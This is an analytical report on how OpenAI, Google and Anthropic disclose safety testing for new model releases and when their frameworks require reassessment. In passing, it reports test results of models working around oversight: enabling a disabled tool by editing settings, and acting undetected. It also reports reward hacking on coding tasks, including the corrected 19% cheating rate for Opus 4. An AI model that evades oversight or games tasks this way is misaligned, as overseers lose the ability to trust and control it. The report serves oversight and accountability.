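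#### What the Hub left out

OpenAI said the Hub's results were a subset of its safety tests and a snapshot that did not show its full efforts. It advised readers to consider them together with its system cards and its assessments under the Preparedness Framework. Readers could not do this for GPT-4.1, because it had no system card.

The Hub had four groups of tests, on disallowed content, jailbreaks, factual errors and conflicting instructions. All of them used text, although GPT-4.1 also accepts images. OpenAI's description of the tests mentions none with very long inputs and leaves out two content tests that OpenAI had run on o1. According to OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), one used the 200 real conversations with the highest toxicity scores in each category of a public collection, and the other checked whether the model refused harmless questions, such as how to kill a Python process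 (a running computer program).

The largest omission was the dangerous-capability evaluations. OpenAI published no results for GPT-4.1 on biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, or persuasion, although it had reported on all of these for GPT-4.5. The only evidence on autonomy was the two programming scores in the launch announcement, which OpenAI had presented as selling points. OpenAI also gave no risk rating and described no testing by outside groups.

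OpenAI may have run these tests, but its release notes mention only the standard safety evaluations. Before it published the system card for deep research, OpenAI had at least confirmed that it had run such tests on that tool. A sentence like that about GPT-4.1 would have taken almost no effort and would have settled the most serious doubt, which is whether OpenAI had run the tests at all.

### OpenAI's practice since

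OpenAI has since published a safety document with most of its notable model releases, and its reasons for skipping or shortening one have been more specific than "not a frontier model".

The clearest case of a release without its own card is o3-pro, a version of o3 that thinks for longer, released on 10 June 2025. In its release notes, OpenAI refers readers to the o3 card because o3-pro "uses the same underlying model". But according to the later GPT-5.5 card, as quoted by the blog 4o4 AI, OpenAI tests the Pro version separately in certain cases where the extra computation could materially affect the risks or the safeguards needed.

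OpenAI usually covers updates to an existing model with an addendum to the model's card, if it writes anything. On 3 October 2025 it changed GPT-5 so that ChatGPT would respond better to people in distress. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which reports on the change, is dated 27 October, 24 days later. The November addendum for GPT-5.1, *GPT-5.1 System Card*, included early measurements from live use as well as the usual tests. The release notes for smaller changes, such as three updates in 2026 to the style of its everyday "Instant" models, mention no safety document, though one may exist.

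It is hard to know in advance which updates are small. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a new version of o4-mini less than a week after deploying it. The company had meant only to improve the length of the model's answers, but its monitoring tools detected a rise in flagged content. This happened within weeks of the sycophancy problem in GPT-4o, which OpenAI also found after release.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a check that could catch some of these problems earlier. OpenAI took recent, anonymised conversations between users and GPT-5.2 Thinking, had the new model rewrite the last reply, and labelled the results automatically to estimate how often the new model would break each policy in ordinary use. For harassment, it predicted that 99.9534% of replies would be acceptable. OpenAI uses the method mainly to look for signs that a new model has got worse. In effect,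 this tests premise 3 directly, and it is fairly easy to run because the company already has the conversations.

The same card shows why later documents cannot make up for the missing GPT-4.1 card. By then, OpenAI had replaced its StrongReject test with a harder one in which a simulated attacker adapts during a conversation. GPT-4.1 scored 0.23 on the old test and has no corresponding score on the new one.

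The treatment of cheaper models has changed the most. GPT-5.6, released in the summer of 2026, consists of the flagship Sol, the lower-cost Terra, and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers all three, although OpenAI could have applied its reasoning about GPT-4.1 and said that Terra and Luna were not frontier models because both were weaker than Sol. OpenAI treated each model as "high" risk in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, the level at which its framework calls for added safeguards. A model can therefore be well behind its developer's best and still reach the risk level the tests are meant to detect.

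OpenAI also published earlier in the process than it had for deep research. The *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) came out on 26 June, the day a small group of trusted partners got access, and the card for the general release followed on 9 July. When OpenAI put revised versions of the models into ChatGPT on 6 August, it wrote another card, *GPT-5.6* (2026), and gave the July and August versions different names because both were still in use.

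This pattern held for the GPT-6 models. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI added the smaller GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to the GPT-6 Astra card as an appendix. In November, the latest entries on its deployment safety page included separate cards for an image generator, a classifier that detects child sexual abuse images, GPT-6 Cyber, and GPT-Live-1.1, whose predecessor had its own card in July. GPT-Rosalind-6 and GPT-6.1 Terra each had an addendum.

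## Gemini 2.5 Pro: released as "experimental", reported on later

Google could not have defended Gemini 2.5 Pro as OpenAI defended GPT-4.1, because it had presented the model as its best. On 25 March 2025 Koray Kavukcuoglu, chief technology officer of Google DeepMind, announced it in *Gemini 2.5* (2025) as "our most intelligent AI model" and said it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Google had no stronger model whose test results could stand in for a new report, so it could not use premise 2. It argued instead from the model's release status, saying that experimental and preview versions came first and the documents would follow.

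Google's own figures support most of the launch claim. In Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), the model had the best single-attempt scores of the models compared on hard science questions and competition maths. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixed more real software faults (70.3% against 63.8%), and GPT-4.5 did better on short factual questions. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, thought the model was strong enough that it almost certainly fell within the White House commitments.

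Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead did not last. OpenAI released o3 on 16 April, and when Google updated its comparison in May, o3 beat the newest Gemini 2.5 Pro on six of the seven tests that had scores for both. Google published its first safety document on Gemini 2.5 Pro the day o3 came out, so the model had no safety report during the three weeks when it had its best claim to lead the industry.

### What "experimental" meant in practice

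On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that Gemini 2.5 Pro had no safety report because it was an "experimental" release. According to TIME's later account of her reasoning, Google releases an experimental model in a limited way, collects feedback and improves the model before the production launch, when it publishes a model card on the safety tests it has already run. Doshi said that Google had already tested Gemini 2.5 Pro for safety.

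This reasoning has some merit, but only if the release is limited. A developer can learn a lot from a small release, and a full report on a version it is about to replace may soon be out of date. But Google lifted the main limit on Gemini 2.5 Pro after four days.

Google first offered the model to subscribers on its paid Gemini Advanced plan and to users of Google AI Studio, a website where developers try out its models. On 29 March it opened the model to everyone with the Gemini app. In a post reproduced by Android Authority (2025), it said it wanted to get the model "into more people’s hands asap". TIME put the number of free users at hundreds of millions. Google included the wider release in *The latest AI news we announced in March*, and by mid-April it was promoting the model to American college students. PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* dates free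 public access to 25 March, presumably because AI Studio was already open.

Some limits remained. Free users had tighter rate limits, according to Engadget's *Google’s new experimental AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, is now available*, and subscribers could give the model much longer inputs. Businesses could not yet use it through Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, and Google had not set prices for heavy use. These limits affected how much people could do with the model more than who could use it. They would hinder someone who wanted to automate thousands of scams much more than someone who needed a few dozen good answers about a pathogen.

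Google also changed the model's label from "experimental" to "preview" without changing the model. The card that Google published for the preview on 16 April reports benchmark scores for the 25 March version, and in May Google renamed the model in that card "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)". Google could therefore have published the same card three weeks earlier, if it had finished the tests and the writing.

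Google treated a later release differently. In May 2025 it announced Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 2.5 Pro considers several hypotheses before it answers. Google wrote in a post that month, *Gemini 2.5*, that it would take extra time for frontier safety evaluations and advice from safety experts because the mode was "defining the frontier". It gave trusted testers access first. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) is dated 1 August. This fit Doshi's description of an experimental release, with a small group of users and more testing before a wider launch.

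### From the launch to the technical report

| Date in 2025 | What Google did | What it disclosed about dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Released Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental | Nothing |
| 29 March | Opened it to all Gemini app users | Nothing |
| 2 April | Told Fortune that model cards were "forthcoming" | Nothing |
| 16 April | Published the first model card | That it ran such tests, with no results |
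| 28 April | Expanded the card to 17 pages | Results in four areas, including a cyber warning |
| 9 May | Updated the card for a new preview version | A partial repeat of the cyber tests |
| 17 June | Dated its technical report | Results from the full set of tests, and an account of outside testing |
| 27 June | Updated the card for the finished model | A referral to the technical report |

In the 2 April statement, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn that the company had run "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations" before the release. Assurance evaluations are tests by Google staff outside the team that built the model. The spokesperson did not mention the evaluations for severe harm, which fall under the Frontier Safety Framework. A week later, Google still had not published a model card.

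#### The first card

The card of 16 April lists Frontier Safety Framework evaluations among the types of testing Google had done but gives no results for them. Google promised a separate report on dangerous capabilities "soon" and a technical report once the 2.5 series became generally available.

The card reports the results of its content tests only as changes from an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. Violations of Google's safety policies fell by 3.6 percentage points on text and 4.2 points on images, but without the underlying rates, a reader cannot tell whether unsafe answers were common or rare. Google named over-refusal and tone as the main safety limitations, as the model sometimes refused harmless requests and could sound "preachy" when it did.

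In the May edition, Google reported new scores for the same March version, using revised tests that it said were not comparable with the old ones. The improvement on images shrank from 4.2 points to 0.8, and the gain in following instructions safely from 12.6 to 4.3.

#### The expanded card

Google added the missing results twelve days after the first card, in the edition of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) dated 9 May. This edition covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cybersecurity; research on machine learning; and deceptive alignment, which here means the ability to work around human oversight. For each area, Google sets critical capability levels (CCLs), at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. It also sets an alert threshold well below each CCL as an early warning.

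Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reach any CCL, and Google concluded that it was unlikely to pose a significant risk of severe harm. But it passed the alert threshold for one cyber CCL, "Cyber Uplift Level 1". A model at that level could cut the cost of a high-impact cyberattack to a tenth or less. Google tested for this with challenges in finding information about a target, building and using hacking tools, and staying hidden. The March version solved 11 of 28 medium challenges and 4 of 12 hard ones, which are set at the level of an experienced cybersecurity professional. Google thought it possible that a revised model would reach the CCL within months, and said it would test more often and speed up its safeguards.

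By then the public had been using the model for about a month. The first card contained no hint of a cyber warning, and Google has not said whether it knew of one on 16 April.

The results in the other areas were less worrying. In biology, the model gave more detailed and accurate answers than Gemini 2.0, but it did not consistently get a user past the key bottlenecks in making a weapon. On deceptive alignment, it solved two of five challenges that tested whether it could act undetected, and two of eleven that tested whether it understood its own situation and could act on it. In one of these, the model had to enable a disabled tool by changing its settings, and it succeeded in 23 of 50 attempts.

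Google said it had expected these results because its tests on Gemini 2.0, the previous generation, "gave us confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach CCLs". This argument is a version of premise 3, with a weaker model as the reference. The gap between the alert threshold and the CCL is meant to allow for the newer model's extra ability. The prediction was correct, but the older results could not have shown that the new model would cross the alert threshold.

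The explanation does not make clear whether Google had finished the tests by 25 March. In the April card, Google wrote that a range of evaluations took place "prior to release". The same sentence in the May edition omits that phrase. The change may be only editorial, but it removed the clearest written statement about when the tests took place.

#### The new preview and the finished model

On 6 May Google released an updated preview with better coding skills, a couple of weeks early so that developers could start building with it (Kilpatrick, 2025, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*). This time Google updated the card within three days. It repeated some of the cyber tests, found roughly the same performance, and relied on the March version's results in the other three areas. It ran new assurance tests only for child safety. Unlike in March, readers could look up the results Google was relying on.

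Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), is dated 17 June, 84 days after the first release. Google had run its full set of dangerous-capability evaluations because Gemini 2.5 Pro showed "marked improvements across the board" over Gemini 2.0 Pro. The later version solved 14 of the 28 medium cyber challenges and 6 of the 12 hard ones. Google called its aptitude at the hard ones "surprisingly high". Part of the rise may come from the number of attempts, because Google gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 30 to 50 tries at each challenge and counted it as solved if any try succeeded. The model did not reach a CCL in any area.

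The machine-learning research results are the best argument for not rushing a report. In the May card, Google wrote that the model reached roughly 10–30% of human expert performance on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. But the summary table gave an average of 0.73, on a scale where 1 is a good human solution. Google had recalculated the table using METR's method without updating the older sentence. In June it reported that the model's best runs scored between 50% and 125% of the best human-written solution. The model still fell short of the alert threshold, which Google had set above human performance because the tasks are short and need little background knowledge.

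Google would therefore have had to correct a full report on the March version. But it corrected its card in May without trouble, and the conclusion that no CCL had been reached stayed the same in every edition.

Some of the evidence in the June report also comes from earlier versions of the model. Google ran the deceptive-alignment tests on the March version. Outside groups spent several weeks testing, mainly on the 6 May preview, and did not test the final model. On 27 June Google updated the model card again and referred readers to the technical report for details.

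### The smaller Flash models

TechCrunch reported in early April that Gemini 2.0 Flash, a faster and cheaper model, also had no model card. Google had already made it generally available, so experimental status cannot explain the delay. By Doshi's reasoning, Google should have published the card at the production launch.

As with 2.5 Pro, Google announced Gemini 2.5 Flash in April 2025 without a report and said that one would come soon. Until then, outsiders could not judge whether it behaved as well as 2.0 Flash. In Google's later automated attacks, 2.5 Flash broke the policy on dangerous content slightly more often than 2.0 Flash did.

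The June technical report covers both Flash models, but in less depth than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google ran its baseline assurance tests on 2.5 Flash, and the 2.5 models as a group did significantly better than the 2.0 models at the cyber challenges. The summary of CCL results covers only Pro, and no outside group had tested a Flash model. Google said that its external testing programme reviews "the most capable Gemini models, with the largest capability jumps". Google could have cited this policy as a reason for shorter reports on the Flash models, but the policy does not explain why a model in general use had no report.

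### The criticism and Google's first replies

Criticism began within days. Transformer, a weekly newsletter on AI, called the release one of the most irresponsible in recent memory and noted that Google's announcement did not contain the word "safety". OpenAI and Anthropic had recently warned that their models were close to being able to help people make biological weapons. The newsletter asked whether Gemini 2.5 Pro, if it was better than those models, also increased that risk. Google did not respond before the newsletter was published.

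When the first card appeared, Bankston called it "meager" and described "a race to the bottom on AI safety and transparency". He offered two explanations for the missing results. Google might not have finished its safety tests before the release, or even by 17 April. Or it might have adopted a policy of withholding results until a model reached all of Google's users. The second explanation matches what Google said better than what it did, since every Gemini user had been able to try the model since 29 March. A spokesperson told Kahn and Nolan that any suggestion that Google had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate". Google did not answer the question about timing, and the results it published 11 days later are compatible with either explanation.

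Experts including Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told TechCrunch that the card contained too little detail to assess the model's risks. Gülen (2025), in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*, summarised the criticism and noted that Google, unlike its rivals, published technical reports only for models it considered past the experimental stage. Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the Secure AI Project, was glad to see a card but doubted that Google would publish further results promptly. He pointed out that Google had last released dangerous-capability results in June 2024, for a model it had announced that February.

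Woodside was partly wrong about the wait, because the expanded card came out within two weeks. But he was right about Google's record. The company had taken about four months to publish its previous set of results, so readers had little reason to trust "coming soon".

### The UK parliamentarians' letter

The dispute returned on 29 August 2025, when the campaign group PauseAI UK published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of London-based Google DeepMind. Sixty parliamentarians from several parties signed it, including the digital rights campaigner Baroness Kidron, the former defence secretary Lord Browne of Ladyton, and the Bishop of Oxford, Steven Croft. Some signatories sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. PauseAI volunteers had gathered support by emailing their representatives.

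PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) accuses Google of failing to honour the Seoul commitments, particularly paragraph VIII, on explaining how outsiders such as governments take part in assessing risks. It complains that Google published no safety report when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, that the model card that followed had no substantive detail on outside evaluations, and that Google would not confirm to journalists whether bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute had tested the model.

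They also rejected the "experimental" label, arguing that a company has deployed a model once anyone on the internet can use it. Croft compared Google to a carmaker that asks the public to report back when the brakes fail.

The letter ended with three requests:

1. Define "deployment" so that it includes any model the public can use.
2. Publish a timeline for the safety reports on all future models.
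3. For each release, name the government agencies and independent testers involved, and say exactly when they did their testing.

A Google DeepMind spokesperson replied that the company was meeting its public commitments, including the Seoul ones. The spokesperson said that Google's models "undergo rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI and other third-party testers", and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

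Google told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the UK AI Security Institute and with outside experts including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, but that the institute received the model only after the 25 March release. The statement that the institute checked the model during development could still be true of later versions, since Google kept revising the model until June, but not of the version released in March.

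### Which charges the commitments support

The charge under paragraph VIII is the best supported. Google mentioned "third party external testers" in its expanded card, and in June it said that they chose their own methods, were paid, and covered fields such as cybersecurity and weapons. It did not name them or say whether any government was involved. Because the promise includes the words "if at all", even the answer "not before release" would have satisfied it. Google gave that answer five months after the release, following pressure from a letter and a reporter.

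Google has a partial defence, because Paragraph VIII sets no deadline and does not expressly require companies to name their testers. On a narrow reading, Google had explained enough by June, except for the role of governments, which it explained in August. This defence rests only on the paragraph's wording, since nothing in Google's later answer would have been hard to disclose in April.

The charge that Google released the model without proper testing is weaker. The promise to assess risks before deployment mentions outside evaluations only "as appropriate", so companies don't have to let outsiders test every model first. Google said it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro internally, and nobody has shown otherwise. PauseAI draws the same distinction in its background document, accusing Google of breaking the "spirit" of the testing promise but of explicitly breaking paragraph VIII.

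The Seoul text doesn't require a report with each release, so the late model card did not breach it, and Google did not need the "experimental" label as a defense. The label would have mattered for the testing promise if Google had claimed that an experimental release was not a deployment, but Google said it had done the testing.

The White House commitments are a bigger problem for Google. They make no exception for experimental releases, and Google itself described Gemini 2.5 Pro as ahead of the industry frontier, so the model needed a report. The commitments set no deadline, so Google could say that it kept the promise late. But such a report should cover dangerous capabilities, and the first card gave no results on them. The earliest document that could count is therefore the expanded card of 28 April, published 34 days after the release.

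The signatories also left out evidence in Google's favour. They described only a minimal card, although Google had published a 17-page document in April and a technical report in June. PauseAI's background document does mention the later reports, and correctly notes that they neither named the outside testers nor made clear whether governments had been involved.

Google met part of the third request by naming some of the testers to TIME and saying that the institute got access after the release, but it did not give exact dates or findings. PauseAI UK's page for the letter now lists 63 signatories and shows no reply from Hassabis. Joseph Miller, the group's director, told TIME that voluntary commitments were "just not working" and called for regulation. The British government had talked of requiring companies to share their safety tests, but by February 2025 it had reportedly delayed its plans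 for an AI law.

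## When developers' own rules call for a new assessment

The White House and G7 texts call for reports on new releases but don't define when a changed model counts as new. Developers decide this in their safety frameworks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is version 2, dated 15 April 2025. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is version 3.1, from April 2026, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026. All three are voluntary. US state laws and the EU code have their own triggers.

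| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A plausible chance of reaching a danger threshold that existing safeguards don't address | For a new version: a material gain in capability that could undermine the case that the risk is acceptable | For an extra analysis between regular reports: a public model "significantly more capable" than the reference |
| Reference | The thresholds and the existing report on safeguards | The last version that had a full assessment | All models whose risks Anthropic has already analysed in public |
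| Who decides | The Safety Advisory Group in doubtful cases; company leaders have the last word on release | Google's internal governance bodies | The Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy; that officer and the chief executive approve the regular reports |
| What the rule requires | Testing; publication only for "major deployments" | Testing; no promise of a public report | Publication, with test results for each model covered |

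### OpenAI's rule

OpenAI sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It writes internal Safeguards Reports on how well its protections reduce a given risk. A deployment falls under the framework if it could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks no existing Safeguards Report addresses. A model that stays well short of High can therefore be much better than its predecessor without needing a new assessment.

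OpenAI gives four examples of what the rule covers:

- every frontier model that it plans to release outside the company, such as o1 or o3
- any agent that substantially advances the frontier of capability, including important agents that only staff use
- a significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as allowing customers to fine-tune it, if the old reports no longer fit
- small updates and distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate larger ones) with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability"

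Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* does not define "frontier model" either. It requires testing for every frontier model, but for a small update only if the update turns out better than expected. It came out the day after GPT-4.1, so the older *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) was in force at the launch. Had version 2 applied, calling GPT-4.1 "not a frontier model" would have affected whether OpenAI had to test it for severe risks, as well as whether it had to publish a system card.

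The fourth example is hard to apply in practice because OpenAI has to notice an unexpected gain before it runs the tests that measure dangerous capabilities. Ordinary benchmarks can provide the first sign. Coding scores are probably a fair guide to some cyber skills, but they are a much weaker guide to whether a model can help someone through the steps of making a pathogen.

Every covered model goes through automated tests, and staff send the results to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. The group can accept that the model is below the thresholds, find that it has crossed one, or ask for a deeper study with outside experts or laboratory work. The company's leaders appoint the group's members and can also decide without it, but the board can reverse their decisions.

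For "major deployments", OpenAI separately promises to publish the scope of its testing, the results in each tracked area and its reasons for going ahead. It does not define "major", so it could test a model fully, publish nothing and still follow its own rules.

Version 2 also removed persuasion from the areas OpenAI tracks, so a gain like GPT-4.5's in that area would no longer prompt a new assessment under this framework.

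In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). It explained that its models were approaching or crossing the framework's thresholds (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*). In version 2, OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. But *Path to Astra*, in which OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity on 1 September, still linked to the April 2025 update.

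#### Adler's objection

Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher who also criticised the release of GPT-4.1, objected that version 2 of the framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. "OpenAI is quietly reducing its safety commitments," he wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2025). He added that he was happy overall to see the framework updated, and that the update had not been strictly required.

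The text largely supports his claim. OpenAI states in a footnote that models it distils, fine-tunes or quantizes (compresses) from a model below the High threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures. The rule still covers these models, because the footnote makes an exception when there is reason to believe that capability has risen significantly. The word "quietly" also seems fair, since the change log describes 12 key changes and none of them concerns the testing of fine-tuned models.

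OpenAI seems not to have answered Adler in public. Its closest thing to an answer is in the framework, where it explains that it now releases better models more often and needs tests that can keep pace. That is a reasonable argument for automating tests but a weaker one for skipping them, because automated tests are easy to repeat. Kevin Bankston's warning about fine-tuned models also applies here.

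The footnote's exemption has become narrower in practice because it covers only models derived from those below High. OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High, so the exemption doesn't cover any model it derives from them. Such a model could still avoid new work under the main rule if its parent's Safeguards Report already addressed the risk.

### Google's rule

Google requires a critical capability assessment, the full set of tests against its critical capability levels (CCLs), before the first external release of a new frontier model. It repeats the assessment for a later version only if that version has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance, and Google believes the increase could undermine its reasons for regarding the model's risks as acceptable.

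To check the first condition, Google compares the new version with the last one that had a full assessment. It does this after each round of post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model's skills and behaviour. It looks at the model's origin, size, modality and scores on general benchmarks, and may also run lighter versions of its dangerous-capability tests. Google had already done something similar with the May 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

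The second condition gives Google more discretion, because a large gain in coding need not lead to a new assessment if Google thinks the model is still far from any CCL. This is sensible if the earlier assessment left a wide margin, but the decision depends on Google's judgment of a model it has not fully tested.

Under the glossary Google added in April 2026, versions count as the same model if their base capabilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. A frontier model is one whose general capabilities "near or exceed those of other Google models". Google therefore defines the frontier relative to its own models, as OpenAI appeared to do with GPT-4.1, though "near" includes models slightly behind its best. Google says it *may* check whether non-frontier models need an assessment. The definitions are less clear about a small model that learned many of its capabilities from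 a larger one, which matters for the Gemini 3 Flash models.

Google also exempts low-risk releases, such as private access for a few trusted testers. The March 2025 release of Gemini 2.5 Pro was too wide to qualify.

The framework does not commit Google to publishing results with a release. If a model reaches a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, Google aims to tell the relevant government authorities and may consider informing other organisations. Google's model cards and Frontier Safety Framework reports therefore go further than the framework requires.

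The previous version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), came out on 22 September 2025. In the accompanying post, Google DeepMind (2025) said the framework gave more detail on risk assessment, including explicit decisions on whether a risk was acceptable. In April 2026 Google added tracked capability levels, which mark significant but less than severe risks and give Google more thresholds to check a new model version against. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis in the Frontier Risk newsletter, judged the update an improvement overall but found the new governance section thin and the framework still dependent on internal judgement. The governance section is a single paragraph, and Google doesn't name a body in it that decides whether a change is material.

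### Anthropic's "notably more capable" test and its replacement

Anthropic's earlier rule was the only one of the three with numbers in it. As Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.1 explains, a model needed comprehensive safety tests if it was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had them. It met that description in either of two cases:

1. It was notably more capable on automated tests in risk-relevant areas, which Anthropic defined as a gain of at least four times in effective compute.
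2. Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other methods of drawing out a model's abilities had accumulated.

Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with improvements in how efficiently the training uses it. A developer that doubled both would quadruple its effective compute. The current policy gives an example in which both triple within a year, for a ninefold gain. At that pace, a developer would reach a fourfold gain in about seven and a half months, so the two parts of the old test would have applied at roughly the same time.

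The second part covered improvements that need little extra compute, such as better prompting or more training on a particular skill. The period was three months until October 2024, when Anthropic lengthened it because the shorter period led its teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones.

The timing of these tests mattered because a late test could have delayed protections. Under the first version of the policy, Anthropic committed to pausing development if a model was about to reach the next capability level and adequate protections were not ready, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

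Under version 3.0 of its policy, announced on 24 February 2026, Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on all its public models and some internal ones, whether or not it has released anything new (Anthropic, 2026). The first of these reports assessed the risk from Anthropic's AI systems together. Similar models may share an analysis if Anthropic justifies the grouping.

Between those reports, Anthropic must publish a risk analysis when it releases a model that it finds "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. The relevant risks are those from chemical and biological weapons, automated research, and misaligned models in high-stakes settings. If Anthropic finds that a model used only internally poses a significantly greater risk from misalignment or automated research than the company has publicly analysed,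 it must publish an analysis within 30 days of that finding. This is the wording of version 3.4, and Anthropic had revised the rule in May 2026.

The change helps outsiders in one way, since the reference must now be a model whose analysis anyone can read. Under this rule, OpenAI could not have used o3 as the reference for GPT-4.1 at launch, because o3 had no card yet. But Anthropic has also replaced "four times" and "six months" with "significantly", which nobody outside the company can check.

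### A short report on a small upgrade

Anthropic applied the old test on 5 August 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4.1, an update to Claude Opus 4. It found that the new model met neither criterion and so needed no new tests under the policy. Opus 4 had come out only in May, so there had hardly been time for six months of further work. Anthropic gave no estimate of effective compute, which makes the first criterion harder to check.

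Anthropic tested Opus 4.1 anyway and published a 22-page addendum to its *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. As Mowshowitz (thezvi) noted in *Opus 4.1 Is An Incremental Improvement*, both the testing and the addendum were optional.

Anthropic ran only automated tests for severe risks. It did not run trials with human participants, expert red-teaming (attempts by specialists to draw out dangerous behaviour) or new tests with government partners before release. Opus 4.1 solved 18 of 35 hacking challenges, compared with 16 for Opus 4, and an average of 18.4 of 42 hard software problems, compared with 16.6. It did slightly worse on a virology task and on several tests of AI research. These results fit Anthropic's description of the update as incremental.

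Anthropic made a slightly stronger case to customers. In its launch post, it advised them to move to the new model "for all uses" and cited Windsurf, a coding platform, which reported a gain about as large as the one from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4 had come with a full system card. But Windsurf's benchmark measures the work of a junior developer, so it is weak evidence about weapons or autonomy risks.

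Anthropic also ran lighter tests of behaviour than usual. It said it expected Opus 4.1 to behave much like Opus 4 because of how it had built the model, so it looked mainly for large, unexpected shifts. In 1,160 simulated conversations with each model, Opus 4.1 went along with extreme misuse about 25% less often than Opus 4. It was slightly worse on some tests of reward hacking, which means using a loophole to satisfy a task without really doing it. On one measure, the rate of such cheating on coding problems that invite it rose from 9% to 12%.

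The addendum also corrected an error in Anthropic's May card. One test gave the models impossible coding tasks and told them not to cheat. The May card had put Opus 4's cheating rate at 5%, and the addendum gave the correct figure, 19%. Anthropic did not fix the May card itself until 2 September. If Anthropic had only pointed Opus 4.1 users to that card in August, it would have given them a figure about a quarter of the correct one. A developer that relies on a reference model's results also repeats any mistakes in them, and a short retest is one way to find those mistakes.

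Anthropic has since published full cards for models that it did not consider its most capable. It found that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond Claude Mythos Preview, yet the model's card runs to 244 pages, according to *Claude Opus 4.8* by Mowshowitz (thezvi). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes that model as no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. Both cards include the comparison with a stronger model as a finding, whereas OpenAI had used the same kind of comparison to explain why GPT-4.1 had no report.

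### How small gains add up

The choice of reference model matters most when a developer releases many small updates. Suppose a developer must run new tests when a model scores at least 20% above the reference, and each release scores 15% higher than the last. The first model has a full assessment and a score of 100.

| Release | Score | Gain on the previous release | Gain on the last tested model | New tests if the reference is the last tested model? |
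|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 115 | 15% | 15% | No |
| 2 | 132 | 15% | 32% | Yes |
| 3 | 152 | 15% | 15% | No |
| 4 | 175 | 15% | 32% | Yes |
| 5 | 201 | 15% | 15% | No |

If the rule compares each release with the previous one, it never triggers, because every step is 15%. By the fifth release the score is 2.01 times the original, and the developer is still relying on tests of the first model. If the rule compares each release with the last tested model, the second release triggers new tests, because its score is 1.15 squared, or 1.32, times that model's. The fourth release triggers them again, so no untested release is ever more than 15% ahead of the last tested model.

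A model that already gets 70% of a test right cannot double its score, and a rise from 5% to 6% is a 20% gain that may mean nothing. Effective compute avoids the first problem because it has no fixed maximum. If each release used one and a half times the effective compute of the last, Anthropic's old rule would have required new tests at the fourth release, when effective compute reached about five times its starting level, or sooner if six months of other improvements had built up first.

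Google also compares a new version with the last one it fully assessed, which guards against this kind of drift. But its second condition weakens this protection, because Google runs new tests after a 32% gain only if it believes the gain undermines its case for safety.

OpenAI's main rule avoids the problem in principle, because a fixed threshold does not move when OpenAI releases another model. The footnote on fine-tuned models may not avoid it. OpenAI could fine-tune a second model from a tested one, then a third from the second. The framework does not make clear whether the third must come from a model that OpenAI itself tested, or whether it is enough that the second was treated as "below High" without testing.

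Anthropic's present rule allows a milder form of the same drift. A system card counts as public analysis, so if every release has one, each model is compared only with the one before it, and a 15% step may never count as "significant". Readers would still have a card for each release, and a Risk Report at least every six months that covers all the public models. The rule is weakest when several short cards in a row each rely on the previous one, because the last thorough tests may then be several releases old.

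## The Gemini 3 Flash models: relying on tests of another model

Google has applied its rule on new versions to the Gemini 3 Flash models. It released five main Flash models between December 2025 and September 2026, and for four of them it relied wholly or mainly on dangerous-capability tests of a different model. Unlike OpenAI with GPT-4.1, Google published a model card each time and named the reference model in it.

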